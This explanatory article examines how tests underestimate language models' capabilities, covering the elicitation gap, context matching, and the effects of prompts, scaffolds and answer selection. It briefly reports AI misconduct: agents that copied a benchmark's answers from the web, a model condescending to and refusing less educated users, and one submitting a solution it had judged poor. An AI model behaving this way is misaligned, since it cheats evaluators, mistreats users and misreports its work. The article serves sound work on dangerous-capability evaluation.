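# Underestimating what AI models can do as a safety risk

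## What it means to underestimate a model

Underestimating a language model means judging it less capable than it is. Testers at the company that built the model, government inspectors, academic researchers and readers of their results can all make this mistake. It matters for AI safety because decisions about releasing a model and what safeguards it needs depend partly on what testers found it could do.

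A language model is a large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes text split into tokens (word pieces) and scores every token in its vocabulary by how likely it is to come next. A program turns the scores into probabilities, picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the function again. Developers first adjust the parameters so that the model predicts the next token across an enormous body of text. They then train it further on examples of good answers, on people's preferences between answers and, for reasoning models, on problems whose solutions a computer can check. This process doesn't produce a list of what the finished model can do, so developers have to test it.

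Most tests are benchmarks, which combine a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. The philosophers Harding and Sharadin stress in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* that a task still has to be turned into an input to the model. "Add 23 and 34" can be presented as a bare sum, as a question in words, or at the end of a row of solved sums. The tester also chooses how to pick tokens from the model's output probabilities, which tools to connect and how long the model may work. These choices make up the setup of the test. For many tasks the setup now includes a scaffold, the software around a model that lets it use tools, keep notes and work in many steps. In *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) call this software the harness and point out that an ability missing from the bare model may appear once a harness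 is added.

### Competence and performance

Cognitive scientists have long distinguished what a creature knows from what it does on a given occasion. The linguist Noam Chomsky drew this distinction in 1965, calling the two competence and performance. English speakers who can't follow a long nested sentence still know the grammar, but they have run out of working memory. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applied the distinction to machines, using two cases from psychology, one where poor performance hid competence and one where it probably didn't. In the first, babies drop their favourite toys as if they didn't know the toys would fall. Psychologists therefore devised a test that didn't require babies to use their hands, a puppet show in which some objects rested on a surface and others floated without support. The babies stared longer at the floating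 objects because they expected them to fall, knowledge that their poor motor control had hidden. In the second, chimpanzees don't learn to speak even when they grow up among people. Their vocal tract might be to blame, so researchers taught sign language to a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the syntax, so even after a fair test the failure looked like a real lack of competence.

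In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) distinguish performance from competence without assuming that a language model knows anything. They define performance as how closely a system's behaviour meets a standard of success, and competence as the computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student might pass a test without competence by cheating, or panic and fail despite being competent. Millière and Rathkopf argue that researchers who study language models almost always guard against mistaking good performance for competence, but neglect the opposite mistake. They use the term "auxiliary oversight" for taking every failure as proof of a missing ability, when something incidental to the ability may have caused it.

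Millière and Rathkopf's examples show that a model can have an ability and still fail a test of it for mundane reasons. To test whether a model tracks grammatical agreement, researchers can ask it which sentence is better, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied". But to answer, the model must also make an explicit judgment about language. Hu and Frank instead compared the probabilities that models gave to the two sentences, and the models often did better. In another case, people had outperformed models on deeply nested sentences, but only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When Lampinen put a few examples into the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better. Millière and Rathkopf also list two other obstacles, too little computation while answering and interference inside the network. For example, a small network learning a form of clock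 arithmetic had already developed a general method while memorised answers were still lowering its score.

### Capability, measured score and the gap between them

"Ideal conditions" is too generous a standard for judging risk, since nobody has unlimited money or skill. According to Harding and Sharadin, people who build and test models mostly work with the looser idea that a model can do something if it reliably succeeds under some set of conditions. Counting only the conditions a particular person could create gives a definition that can be quantified.

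Let p(s) be the model's success rate on a kind of task under setup s. Its *capability*, for a given user, is the highest p(s) over all the setups that this user could afford. Its *performance* is what it did in one particular test with one setup, and the *measured score* is the best performance over the setups that the testers tried. *Elicitation* is the work of getting a model to show what it can do, by prompts, tools, fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) or more computing time. The *elicitation gap* is what remains undone:

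elicitation gap = capability − measured score

Suppose that testers give a model 100 security exercises. It solves 12 when given only the question, 31 when the prompt includes solved examples, and 44 when it has a tool for running code. The testers stop there and report 44, but a determined user could build a scaffold that raises the score to 70. For that user, the model's capability is 70 and the elicitation gap is 26 points. The testers calculated their results correctly and reported them honestly, but they cannot work out the size of the gap from those results.

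What a model can do depends on who is using it. Somebody who can write a good prompt but cannot connect a tool gets 31 from the same model, so for that person the reported 44 is too high. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, says malicious users differ in their skill with elicitation techniques, their computing resources, and their expertise in the subject, which they need for writing prompts and judging the output. Some rules for testing already reflect this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's policy of matching the resources for elicitation to those of the actors it worries about. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers asks for a similar match, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025).

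Harding and Sharadin regard a fine-tuned model as a new model because its parameters have changed. They add that if a very small amount of further training is enough for success, this is indirect evidence that the original model already had the ability. Whether the fine-tuned model counts as new matters little for judging what a user could bring about, because fine-tuning is one more setup available to anyone with the access and the money.

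### Success and failure as evidence

Because capability is a maximum, one good result shows that it is at least that high. In the example, the 44 shows that capability is at least 44 for anyone able to use the third setup. Poor results, however many, cannot show that capability is no higher, because another setup may do better. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, say that tests can establish lower bounds on what a model can do but not upper bounds. They cite a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo first exploited 5% of a class of software flaws, then 71% at the first attempt with a different scaffold. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) calls the point about bounds a commonplace.

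A failure is still some evidence that the ability is missing, as it was with Nim. How strong that evidence is depends on how likely the test was to reveal the ability if it was there. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 50% chance that a model can do some task, and her test never shows an ability the model lacks. A failure should lower her estimate to about 9% if her test would reveal a real ability 90% of the time, but only to about 41% if it would do so 30% of the time. Testers have trouble knowing which case they are in. Barnett and Thiergart see no principled method for telling whether testers have drawn out all that a model can do.

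The rule that success proves ability has limits, and the first is statistical. If 20 setups each have a true success rate of 40%, and each is run on its own sample of 100 tasks, chance alone will scatter their scores with a standard deviation of about 5 points. The best of the 20 will score near 49% on average, so a tester who reports only that score will overestimate the model by about 9 points. Testers can correct for this by choosing the setup on one set of tasks and scoring it on another, where the advantage that came from luck disappears.

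A more drastic version of the problem arises when testers pick the best result separately for each question. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) compared models' accuracy on the original wording of questions with their accuracy when a correct answer to any paraphrase counted. The second figure was substantially higher, especially for mid-strength models. Some of the difference may be knowledge that the models didn't show when given the original wording, but the second measure also rewards guessing. A model that guesses at random among four options, afresh for each of ten paraphrases, will choose the right answer at least once on 94% of questions. A user who doesn't know the answer can't tell which of the ten replies to keep. If the user can check the replies, for instance by seeing whether a program runs, it is reasonable to make ten attempts and keep one that passes, and the higher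 figure is the right one to report.

Harding and Sharadin illustrate the point about luck with an extreme case, an imaginary model called UNIFORM that ignores its input and picks every token at random. UNIFORM would print any given correct answer in some run, but it can do almost nothing. They therefore require reliable success across many tasks. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) likewise sets a minimum probability of success to distinguish stable ability from lucky guesses. The right minimum depends on the harm in question. Harding and Sharadin allow that a model that produces hate speech in even one situation may be cause for concern, but a single correct sum would not justify trusting a model to do the accounts.

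A model can also succeed by doing something other than the task. If it has been told to output 57 whatever the question, it will answer 23 + 34 correctly without adding anything. Harding and Sharadin's own definition adds a requirement to deal with this: a model has an ability if, under some set of conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever its output is best explained as directed at the task. They use "trying" as shorthand for this, without presuming that the model has a mind. Changing the input can test for it. If the model is adding, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24 and stay the same when "plus" replaces the plus sign. The requirement also excludes prompts that contain the solution, which would otherwise be the best setup, and it excludes cheating. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) describes a case of cheating in which web-browsing agents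 found a benchmark's answers online and copied them.

### The claim in dispute

The strong claim about underestimation is that observers systematically judge models to be less capable than they are, and that this is dangerous by itself, even if every tester is honest and competent. The claim does not depend on models underperforming on purpose during tests, which researchers call sandbagging. Systematic underestimation might not be dangerous if developers left a wide enough margin for error.

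The way people report results contributes to underestimation. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) argue that a claim about what a model can do describes only one testing configuration if it omits how the testers elicited the capability. Readers who take such a claim as a verdict on the model, or on AI in general, will tend to mistake the measured score for the model's capability, because the results don't show the gap between the two.

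The opposing view is that models are overestimated as well as underestimated, or mostly overestimated. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, argue that benchmarks can both overstate and understate what models do in real use. Any task precise enough to test is also precise enough to train for, so a high score may not carry over to messier work. Yet an agent that could do the work may fail a test because it met a CAPTCHA or a limit on how often it could call a service. Kapoor and colleagues also warn that a best-case success is weak evidence of how a typical attempt will go, which is a reason not to treat the highest score anyone has obtained as a description of everyday use. Van Duijn and colleagues distinguish the same two errors, using "anthropomorphism" for reading human-like abilities too readily into a model's output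 and "anthropocentric bias" for dismissing an ability because the model does not exercise it in a recognisably human way.

Neither side denies that some test results are too low. They disagree about whether tests underestimate models on balance, and about how much harm underestimates and overestimates each do. A false negative, where a test misses a capability the model has, can leave the model classed below a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which a developer or a law requires stronger safeguards. A false positive can lead to safeguards the model did not need. If false negatives do far more harm than false positives, underestimation could be the greater danger even if it is less common.

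## Models that match the competence of their context

Developers train language models on text by writers of every skill level, so predicting the next token of a document depends partly on judging who wrote it. A clumsy essay usually stays clumsy, so training pushes the model to continue it clumsily. A capable model may therefore do poorly on a test if its context, meaning all the text it receives before it answers, looks like the work of somebody who would get the answer wrong.

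Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, argued that a model predicting the next word can infer properties of the person likely to have written the text so far, and that these inferred properties then influence what it writes. The property that matters here is skill. Call the context x, the continuation y and the author's skill s. The probability of a continuation is then an average over the possible authors, weighted by how likely each one is:

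p(y|x) = Σ p(s|x) p(y|x, s)

The sum runs over skill levels. The factor p(s|x) is the probability that the author of the context has skill s, and p(y|x, s) is the probability that such an author would write y next. The equation follows from the rules of probability. A model that predicts text well will roughly follow it, whether or not any part of the network computes the two factors separately.

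Suppose there are only two kinds of author, a strong one who answers a certain kind of question correctly 90% of the time and a weak one who does so 30% of the time. If the context makes the weak author 10% likely, the model's success rate is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3, or 84%. If the context makes the weak author 80% likely, the rate is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3, or 42%. A tester who tried only the second context would report 42%, but a user able to write the first one would get 84% from the same model on the same questions, so the elicitation gap would be at least 42 points.

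A few mistakes in the context are enough to move a model from one case towards the other. If the weak author starts at 10%, one wrong answer raises the odds that the author is weak from 1:9 to 7:9, a probability of 44%, because the weak author gives wrong answers seven times as often as the strong one (70% against 10%). The model's success rate then drops from 84% to 64%, and a second wrong answer lowers it to 39%. A right answer in place of the first wrong one would have raised it only to 88%. This assumes that the model can distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A model too weak to detect the mistakes has no basis for lowering its estimate of the author, so context matching could reduce a strong model's success rate more than a weak one's.

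Small language models trained on chess show something close to this. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024) studies models that learned the game only by predicting the next character in written records of games. It derives a "skill vector" from a model's activations (the numbers that pass between its layers), which is a direction that corresponds to the players' skill. When games began from a board scrambled by 20 random moves, adding this vector to the activations doubled an 8-layer model's win rate against a weak chess engine and multiplied a 16-layer model's by 2.6. One possible explanation given in the paper is that 20 random moves look like the work of bad players, so the model goes on to predict bad players' moves. Scrambled boards are also unfamiliar, which could account for some of the poor play, but the models could evidently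 play such positions better than they did.

### Bugs in the prompt

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) reported the first measurement of context matching in code. It introduced Codex, a GPT model that OpenAI had trained further on public code from GitHub, and a test called HumanEval. In HumanEval, a model writes a short Python function from a description, and the function must pass a set of automatic checks.

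Chen and colleagues wrote subtly buggy solutions to 30 of the problems. The code runs without raising an error but sometimes gives the wrong answer. For example, one function should list the planets whose orbits lie between two given planets. The buggy version works if the first planet is nearer the Sun but returns nothing if it is farther away. The researchers then tested 158 problems, placing three solved examples before each one, either all correct or all buggy, and compared the results with those from a prompt without examples. They never included the problem being tested among its own examples.

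Codex wrote worse code after buggy examples than after correct ones, and the gap grew with the size of the model. Both kinds of example had the same format and came from the same set of problems, so the difference is hard to attribute to anything except the bugs. Telling Codex to write correct code even if the previous code contained bugs helped only a little. Codex also did significantly worse with no examples than after correct ones. A prompt without examples may not be a neutral test of a model's ability, because on GitHub a bare function description could be followed by code of any quality.

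The gap widens with model size, which fits the author-inference explanation. A larger model can write better code when the context suggests a good programmer, and it is also more likely to detect an off-by-one error in the prompt. Chen and colleagues considered another explanation, that the buggy prompts were so unlike the training data that they impaired the model's performance. They thought this unlikely to matter much, since GitHub contains plenty of poor code and they had designed the bugs to resemble common ones. They classed the behaviour as misalignment because Codex was capable of better code and didn't produce it, but their explanation doesn't involve concealment. They say it is better to think of Codex as "trying" to continue the prompt than as "trying" to help the user.

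Later studies of buggy code are harder to interpret. *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs*, from 2023, put the potential bug inside the function the model had to finish. A single potential bug cut the pass rate of one model, CodeGen-2B-mono, by more than half. But a correct completion had to work around the bug, which is harder than writing the function from scratch, so the drop may have little to do with any inference about the code's author.

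*LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025) reports tests of seven models, including GPT-4 and GPT-4o, on completing passages of real software where programmers had previously made mistakes. GPT-4 completed 12.27% of these passages correctly, compared with 29.85% for ordinary code. Across the seven models, 44.44% of the bugs were identical to the historical ones. The models may have been matching the competence of the surrounding code, but they could also have reproduced these bugs by recalling the faulty versions from their training data. None of the seven was a reasoning model.

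### The Maia-2 experiment

When a language model gives poor output, it is difficult to tell whether it lacks the knowledge or has it and doesn't use it, because both skill and knowledge are hard to measure. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied chess instead, where ratings measure skill and a computer can work out the best move. They used Maia-2, a network trained to predict the moves that people make. It takes a position and both players' ratings, which are grouped into 11 categories from below 1100 to 2000 and above. Given a low rating, it predicts a weak player's move, including mistakes.

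The researchers kept the network and the position fixed and changed only the rating. They collected more than a million positions in which Maia-2 chose a blunder at the lowest rating, switched to the best move at some higher rating and did not switch back. They defined a blunder as a move that lowers the player's winning probability by more than 10 percentage points.

They first asked whether Maia-2 represents less information about a position when the rating is low. They listed 172 facts that can be true or false of a position, such as whether a particular piece is under threat. For each fact they trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the network's internal activations whether the fact holds. The probes averaged about 96% accuracy, and for a typical fact, accuracy varied across the 11 ratings with a standard deviation of just 0.57 percentage points. Probes trained at one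 rating also worked well at the others. So when Maia-2 left a piece to be captured, the information that the piece was under threat was usually still present in the network.

Next they tested whether that information was enough to support better moves. They froze all of Maia-2 except the output layer, which turns the final activations into a choice of move and holds 8.2% of the parameters. For each of 71 facts, they retrained a separate copy of this layer to predict the move Maia-2 chose at its highest rating. On positions held out of training, the share of best moves rose from 14.4% to 82.8% in the lowest rating band, but only from 89.4% to 91.2% in the highest.

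The new output layers do not seem to have simply learned to play better chess. If they had, a layer trained on one fact should also have helped in positions that depend on other facts, but from the second-lowest rating band upwards, such layers did worse on average than the original. To test whether the layers had instead learned to correct the low-rating activations they saw in training, Jiao and colleagues trained new layers only on activations from the highest rating. These still reached 80.0% in the lowest band, which means that a layer fitted to strong play could read good moves directly from the activations behind weak play. In a separate test without retraining, the researchers amplified internal features associated with the relevant fact. This brought the lowest band to 42.7%, compared with 16.3% when they amplified random features.

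The study is good evidence that a single item in a network's input can make it play far below its knowledge. The 82.8% figure applies to positions chosen because Maia-2 already finds the best move in them at a higher rating, and each specialised layer helps only with its own kind of position, so the figure doesn't show that a strong general player is hidden at the low setting. The 172 facts concern only the current board, not plans several moves deep.

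The experiment can't show that language models work the same way. Maia-2's developers built it to imitate weak players and gave it an explicit rating to match, whereas a chatbot's developers want good answers and its prompt contains no such rating. Jiao and colleagues acknowledge this limit and add that their results don't establish that weak outputs from language models reflect deliberate concealment.

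*Overthinking the Truth* (2023) describes a partial parallel in language models. When prompts contained examples with wrong labels, the models tended to give wrong labels too. Switching off the later layers of the network increased accuracy on a set of sentences from financial news, as though the earlier layers had found the right answer and the later ones had replaced it with an imitation of the examples. Removing five attention heads, components that carry information from one part of the text to another, reduced the effect of the wrong examples by 32.6% on the same data and did no harm when the examples were right. However, consistently wrong labels might mean that the labels have a new meaning rather than that their author is incompetent, so a person given the same prompt could reasonably be unsure what to do.

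### Errors in a model's own history

In a long task, much of the context is the model's own earlier work. If that work contains mistakes, context matching should lead to more of them. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* with a task simple enough that most models had no trouble with a single step. The model receives a dictionary that pairs five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. Each turn, it gets one word and has to add that word's number to a running total. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong, so an earlier mistake did not automatically make later turns count as wrong.

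Accuracy per turn fell as the task went on, which could have been due to the growing length of the text or to the mistakes in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues wrote the model's earlier answers themselves, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. When the history had no errors, models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect. Their accuracy fell as the share of planted errors rose, as it did for small models. Greater size had largely removed the effect of length but not the effect of errors, which the researchers call self-conditioning.

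The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode switched on, which were as accurate at turn 100 when all their earlier answers were wrong as when all were right. Sinha and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching the right result, may weaken its tendency to produce the likeliest continuation. Or earlier turns may not affect the models because they work out each new turn separately; their reasoning did not refer back to their earlier answers. Asking ordinary models to reason step by step did not remove the effect, which suggests that the training matters. Asking models to check their previous total did not fully remove it. Dropping older turns from the context helped, but that works only in tasks where those turns are no longer needed.

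The same researchers looked for self-conditioning in more realistic work by reading annotated failures from three agent benchmarks. They judged that about 20% of the failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld resembled it. These estimates are loose, because an agent that keeps repeating a useless search may be imitating its own history or may be unable to find a better approach.

Some errors persist because the model copies an earlier wrong value, not because its standard of work has dropped. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, had Qwen3-8B, with reasoning off, process a long series of records and number each one. Partway through, he added 10 to the number in one of the model's past answers. In all 20 runs, the model carried on counting from the wrong value. It still added one correctly each time, so its later steps would count as correct by Sinha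 and colleagues' measure. When Serval repeated the true count before each message, the model returned to the right value within two steps in all 20 runs. Copying a wrong value can ruin a long test, as can a greater tendency to make new mistakes, but only the latter is context matching.

A user who clears the history after a mistake and starts again may get considerably more from the model than such a test suggests.

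### The expert default

Most people use models that have been trained further after learning to predict text. This further training teaches them to give good answers, even to badly written questions. In the equation, it moves nearly all the weight of p(s|x) to skilled authors, or makes the answer depend less on s. If the training worked perfectly, a clumsy prompt would get the same answer as a careful one.

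Some evidence of an expert default comes from models' attempts to judge how hard questions are for students. In *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?*, Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) asked models to label reading and writing questions from a college admissions test as easy, medium or hard. Of the questions that students had found hard, GPT-5.4 labelled 57% easy and 38% medium, and GPT-5 labelled none hard. Wang and colleagues suggest a "curse of knowledge", in which models find the questions easy and misjudge what students will find difficult. Telling models to respond as weak, average or good students had mixed and mostly limited effects, except that the weak-student persona raised GPT-5's agreement with the true difficulty levels from 0.14 to 0.43 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). So a prompt can shift the default, at least in judging difficulty.

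Personas offer a more direct test. If models matched whatever author the prompt suggested, an expert persona should raise their accuracy and an uneducated one should lower it sharply. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested many personas on nine open-weight models and 27 tasks in factual knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Expert personas usually helped or made no significant difference, but they lowered accuracy on some tasks. Each step up in the persona's education raised accuracy by 0.7 percentage points on average. Across the six levels, from "uneducated" to graduate, the gain is about 3.5 points, a small fraction of the 42-point difference in the two-author example.

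Luz de Araujo and colleagues saw much larger effects from details unrelated to skill. Giving the model a name or a favourite colour lowered accuracy by almost 30 points in the most extreme case. That figure is for the worst of several irrelevant personas, so it overstates the typical effect. But it shows that a prompt can lower a score without making the author look less able. A tester would still underestimate the model, but for a different reason.

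*Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) reports that every version of an expert persona lowered accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. On MT-Bench, a set of conversational tasks, expert personas improved writing and information extraction but made coding worse. The paper proposes that additional instructions interfere with knowledge the model acquired while learning to predict text. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that a model raises its performance to match a described expert. They would make sense if the model already answers as an expert by default and the persona gives it one more thing to attend to.

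### Users who seem less educated

A model's accuracy can also depend on who it appears to be answering. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024) reports tests in which GPT-4, Claude and Llama 3 received descriptions of users with different levels of education and English proficiency. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, all three models were less accurate for less educated users and for non-native English speakers, with the largest drop for users who were both. The effects were weaker on SciQ, a set of science questions, where GPT-4's slight drop in accuracy for less educated users was not statistically significant.

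Here the context describes the reader of the answer, not its author. A model that has learned how people address different readers might simplify, condescend or hold things back. Claude used condescending or mocking language in 43.74% of its replies to less educated users, compared with less than 1% for highly educated users. It also refused to discuss certain topics with less educated users from Iran or Russia. A refusal lowers measured accuracy, but a tester can't tell from it whether the model knew the answer.

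A larger study varied the writing itself rather than a description of the writer. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) took requests that people had written to chatbots in Chinese, had a model translate each into English at several levels of fluency, and gave a sample of 5,000 to 34 open-weight models. The models did not copy spelling or grammar mistakes into their answers, but they did mirror broader qualities, so requests with poor organisation or a limited vocabulary tended to get answers with the same weaknesses.

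Answer quality also varied with the fluency of the request. Zhou and colleagues scored each request from 1 to 4 on several aspects of fluency, and each answer from 1 to 5. Going from 1 to 4 on a single aspect was associated with an answer about 0.12 to 0.42 points better, compared with about 0.21 points for a model ten times as large. Part of this difference must come from lost information, since any reader learns less from a vague request. The researchers suggest this too, noting that two of the most influential aspects, content and mechanics, affect how clear a request is. All the tasks involved writing, where a model might be right to match the user's register, and another model did the scoring, agreeing only moderately with human judges. The results are therefore weak evidence about whether a clumsy prompt would lower a score in mathematics or computer security.

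### How much remains in reasoning models

Reasoning models can also make their own errors worse, but apparently in a different way. *FoE* (2026) traces how a model reuses a wrong value or assumption in later reasoning steps, producing further errors. When the model rechecks its work, the apparent correction often changes the wording but keeps the wrong value. This is more like Serval's counter, which carried a wrong number forward, than like a model imitating a careless author.

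Agents recover from many of their mistakes. *When to Intervene?* (2026) studied pairs of errors within a run, where the agent had already recovered from the first. Agents recovered from 56.8% of the second errors, and from 76.0% when both errors were of the same type. The record of the run included the earlier repair, which the agent could reuse. If past errors mainly lowered an agent's standard of work, recovery should be less likely when an error is repeated. The sample excludes runs where the agent never recovered from its first mistake, so these rates may overstate how often agents recover in general.

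*Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues, 2026) compares how models continue from a history that falsely looks correct and from one that accurately shows an error. The researchers stopped agents partway through tasks such as filling in a weekly plan, at 319 points where an agent had saved a wrong value, and had either GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 take over. In one version, they rewrote the history so that the earlier agent seemed to have saved the right value, but left the wrong one in the plan. In another, they left the error visible and added a note that pointed it out and gave the right value.

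The spotless history produced the worse work, although the simplest version of context matching predicts the opposite. With this falsified history, the share of the next few entries that the new agent got right fell from 50% to 44%. With the truthful note, it was 66%, compared with 51% for a note of equal length that contained no information. The experiment isn't a clean test of author inference, because the falsified history also presented an unfinished job as done. But any benefit from a record of competent work was too small to make up for that false information.

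For a 2026 reasoning model answering a clearly worded question, context matching probably lowers scores by a few percentage points at most. The Qwen3 results and the small effect of education personas both suggest this. The loss is likely to be larger when a tester uses a model trained only on text prediction, switches reasoning off, asks the model to play a novice, or fills the prompt with poor examples. The main uncertainty is code, because Sinha and colleagues' finding that reasoning removes self-conditioning comes from one family of models doing simple sums, and neither Codex nor the models in *LLMs are Bug Replicators* reasoned before answering. Repeating Chen and colleagues' experiment on a current reasoning model would need only their published prompts and a few hundred short programs.

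## What prompts, tools and fine-tuning bring out

The elicitation method that takes the least effort is removing a clumsy or error-filled context. Testers can also rewrite the instructions, connect tools, collect several answers and keep the best, set copies of the model to work together, or train it further. These methods are hard to compare because they raise scores on different tests, and gaining 10 points on a mathematics test may take more ability than gaining 10 points on a quiz.

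Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, converted such gains into training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training a model. Suppose a model trained with compute C scores 40% on a test, or 55% with a calculator. To score 55% without a calculator, a model would need more training compute, C′. The value of the calculator on this test is

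compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

If C′ is five times C, the calculator improves performance on the test as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would. It may not help at all on another test. The measure also doesn't work for tasks that a model can't do at all on its own, such as synthesising a chemical with laboratory equipment.

Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own. They searched other researchers' results for cases where a smaller model with some improvement beat a larger one without it, which gives a minimum for the gain. Most of the improvements they surveyed were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some more than a twentyfold increase. The AI Security Institute cites a range of five to twenty times, but the individual estimates vary far more than that:

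| Method | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time training cost, as a share of original training | Cost of running the model, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples in the prompt | over 26 on one set of language tests, about 2 on others | none | 5 to 50 times |
| Reasoning step by step | about 9 on school mathematics | none | up to 10 times |
| Calculator, search engine and other tools | over 20 on facts, arithmetic and dates, none on translation | 0.1% | unchanged |
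| Choosing the best of 100 solutions | over 26 on a mathematics test | 0.05% | 200 times |
| An agent that searches through possible solutions | over 10 on programming | none | 80 times |
| Training to follow instructions | over 3,900 on following instructions, none on many other tests | 0.3% | unchanged |

The table describes models that are now several years old. Developers have since made step-by-step reasoning and instruction-following part of ordinary training, so models tested in 2026 already have much of this gain. Davidson and colleagues had little confidence in any single estimate but thought the overall picture was informative.

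### Prompts and worked examples

When testers change only the prompt, they can state the task more clearly, ask for a plan or add solved examples. The examples show what kind of answer the tester wants. For a model trained only to predict text, they also suggest that the text has a competent author. Asking for step-by-step reasoning helps because the model does a limited amount of calculation for each token, and writing down intermediate results lets it use them in later steps.

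Davidson and colleagues found that step-by-step prompting helped newer models less than older ones, and reasoning models work step by step without being asked. Failed prompts are still weak evidence that a model lacks an ability, since nobody can try every wording.

### Tools and scaffolds

A model uses a tool by writing a command. The scaffold carries out the command and adds the result to the model's context. A calculator doesn't make arithmetic slips, a search engine can find facts the model never learned, and running a program exposes its bugs. But access to a tool doesn't guarantee a better score. Toolformer, the model behind the tools row in the table, hardly improved at translation even though it could use a translation system.

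The scaffold can change a score a great deal. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested five models with three scaffolds on GAIA, a set of assistant tasks that involve browsing the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. The simplest scaffold, ReAct, has the model alternate between reasoning and acting. In Planner-then-executor, the model writes a whole plan without tools, and a fresh session carries it out. Planner-Actor-Rater divides the work among three roles, one of which reviews progress.

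On the harder of two levels, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy was 28 percentage points higher with its best scaffold than with its worst, while GPT-5.5's was only 6 points higher. Opus, the strongest of the three Claude models Starace tested, gained the most from the more structured scaffolds at this level, contrary to his prediction that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold.

A software fault stopped about a fifth of Opus's runs with the two structured scaffolds, and Starace left those runs out when calculating the 28-point gap. Counting them as failures halves the gap to 14 points. That is too low if Opus would have completed many of those tasks, but leaving the runs out overstates the gap if the fault mostly struck runs on difficult questions. ReAct also had a different set of tools, which could explain part of the gap. All the models ran with reasoning switched off, so the effect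 on a model that reasons before acting could be larger or smaller.

A scaffold that took more work to build isn't necessarily better. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex*, by the research organisation METR (2026), compared METR's general-purpose testing scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI had optimised for their own models. METR measured each combination's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. It then resampled the results many times to see how stable they were. Claude Opus 4.5 did better with Claude Code than with ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, about what a coin toss would give. GPT-5 did better with Codex than with METR's scaffold in only 14.5%.

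Anthropic designed Claude Code, and OpenAI designed Codex, for users who check on the work as it proceeds, but METR's tests had no user. In Codex, GPT-5 sometimes ended a run by offering to do more, though nobody was there to reply. In one Claude Code run, Opus made a four-step plan, found at the fourth step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway.

Ordinary technical faults can also lower a score. METR found that its scoring program had rejected some correct answers because they contained spaces or line breaks, so it rescored those runs. The AI Security Institute's elicitation protocol includes a search for gross failures of this kind. Testers following its checklist also establish a baseline, run a pilot study and keep training examples separate from test questions. Researchers at the institute report both the methods that worked and those that didn't, so that colleagues don't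 repeat the failures. The institute treats the more creative parts of elicitation as evolving norms, since writing good prompts and scaffolds is partly a craft.

### Choosing among several answers

A tester can let the model attempt a task several times and submit one of the results. If each attempt has an independent 20% chance of success, at least one of ten will succeed 89% of the time. The final score depends on how well the tester can pick out a success. If the tester picks a correct answer 60% of the time when there is one, the score rises from 20% to about 54%.

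Testers can use a program to check answers for some tasks and train another model to judge them for others. Davidson and colleagues describe an experiment in which Cobbe and colleagues had a model write 100 solutions to each mathematics problem, while a fine-tuned copy estimated how likely each solution was to be right. This is the method in the table that made the model 200 times as expensive to run, and a test with a small token budget would not allow it.

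The simplest way to choose among a model's answers is by vote, taking the most common one. Voting filters out random mistakes but makes consistent ones more likely to be chosen. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and the same wrong answer 45% of the time, collecting more answers makes the wrong one more likely to win. Choosing among answers also fails when a task allows only one attempt, such as an attack in which a mistake would alert the target.

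### Several cooperating copies

Testers can have copies of a model split up planning, doing and reviewing the work, or debate to reach a better answer. A reviewer that starts with a fresh context doesn't have the worker's mistakes in its history, so it should be less likely to repeat them. On Starace's harder tasks, the structured scaffolds recovered from mistakes partway through more often than ReAct did and made fewer tool calls.

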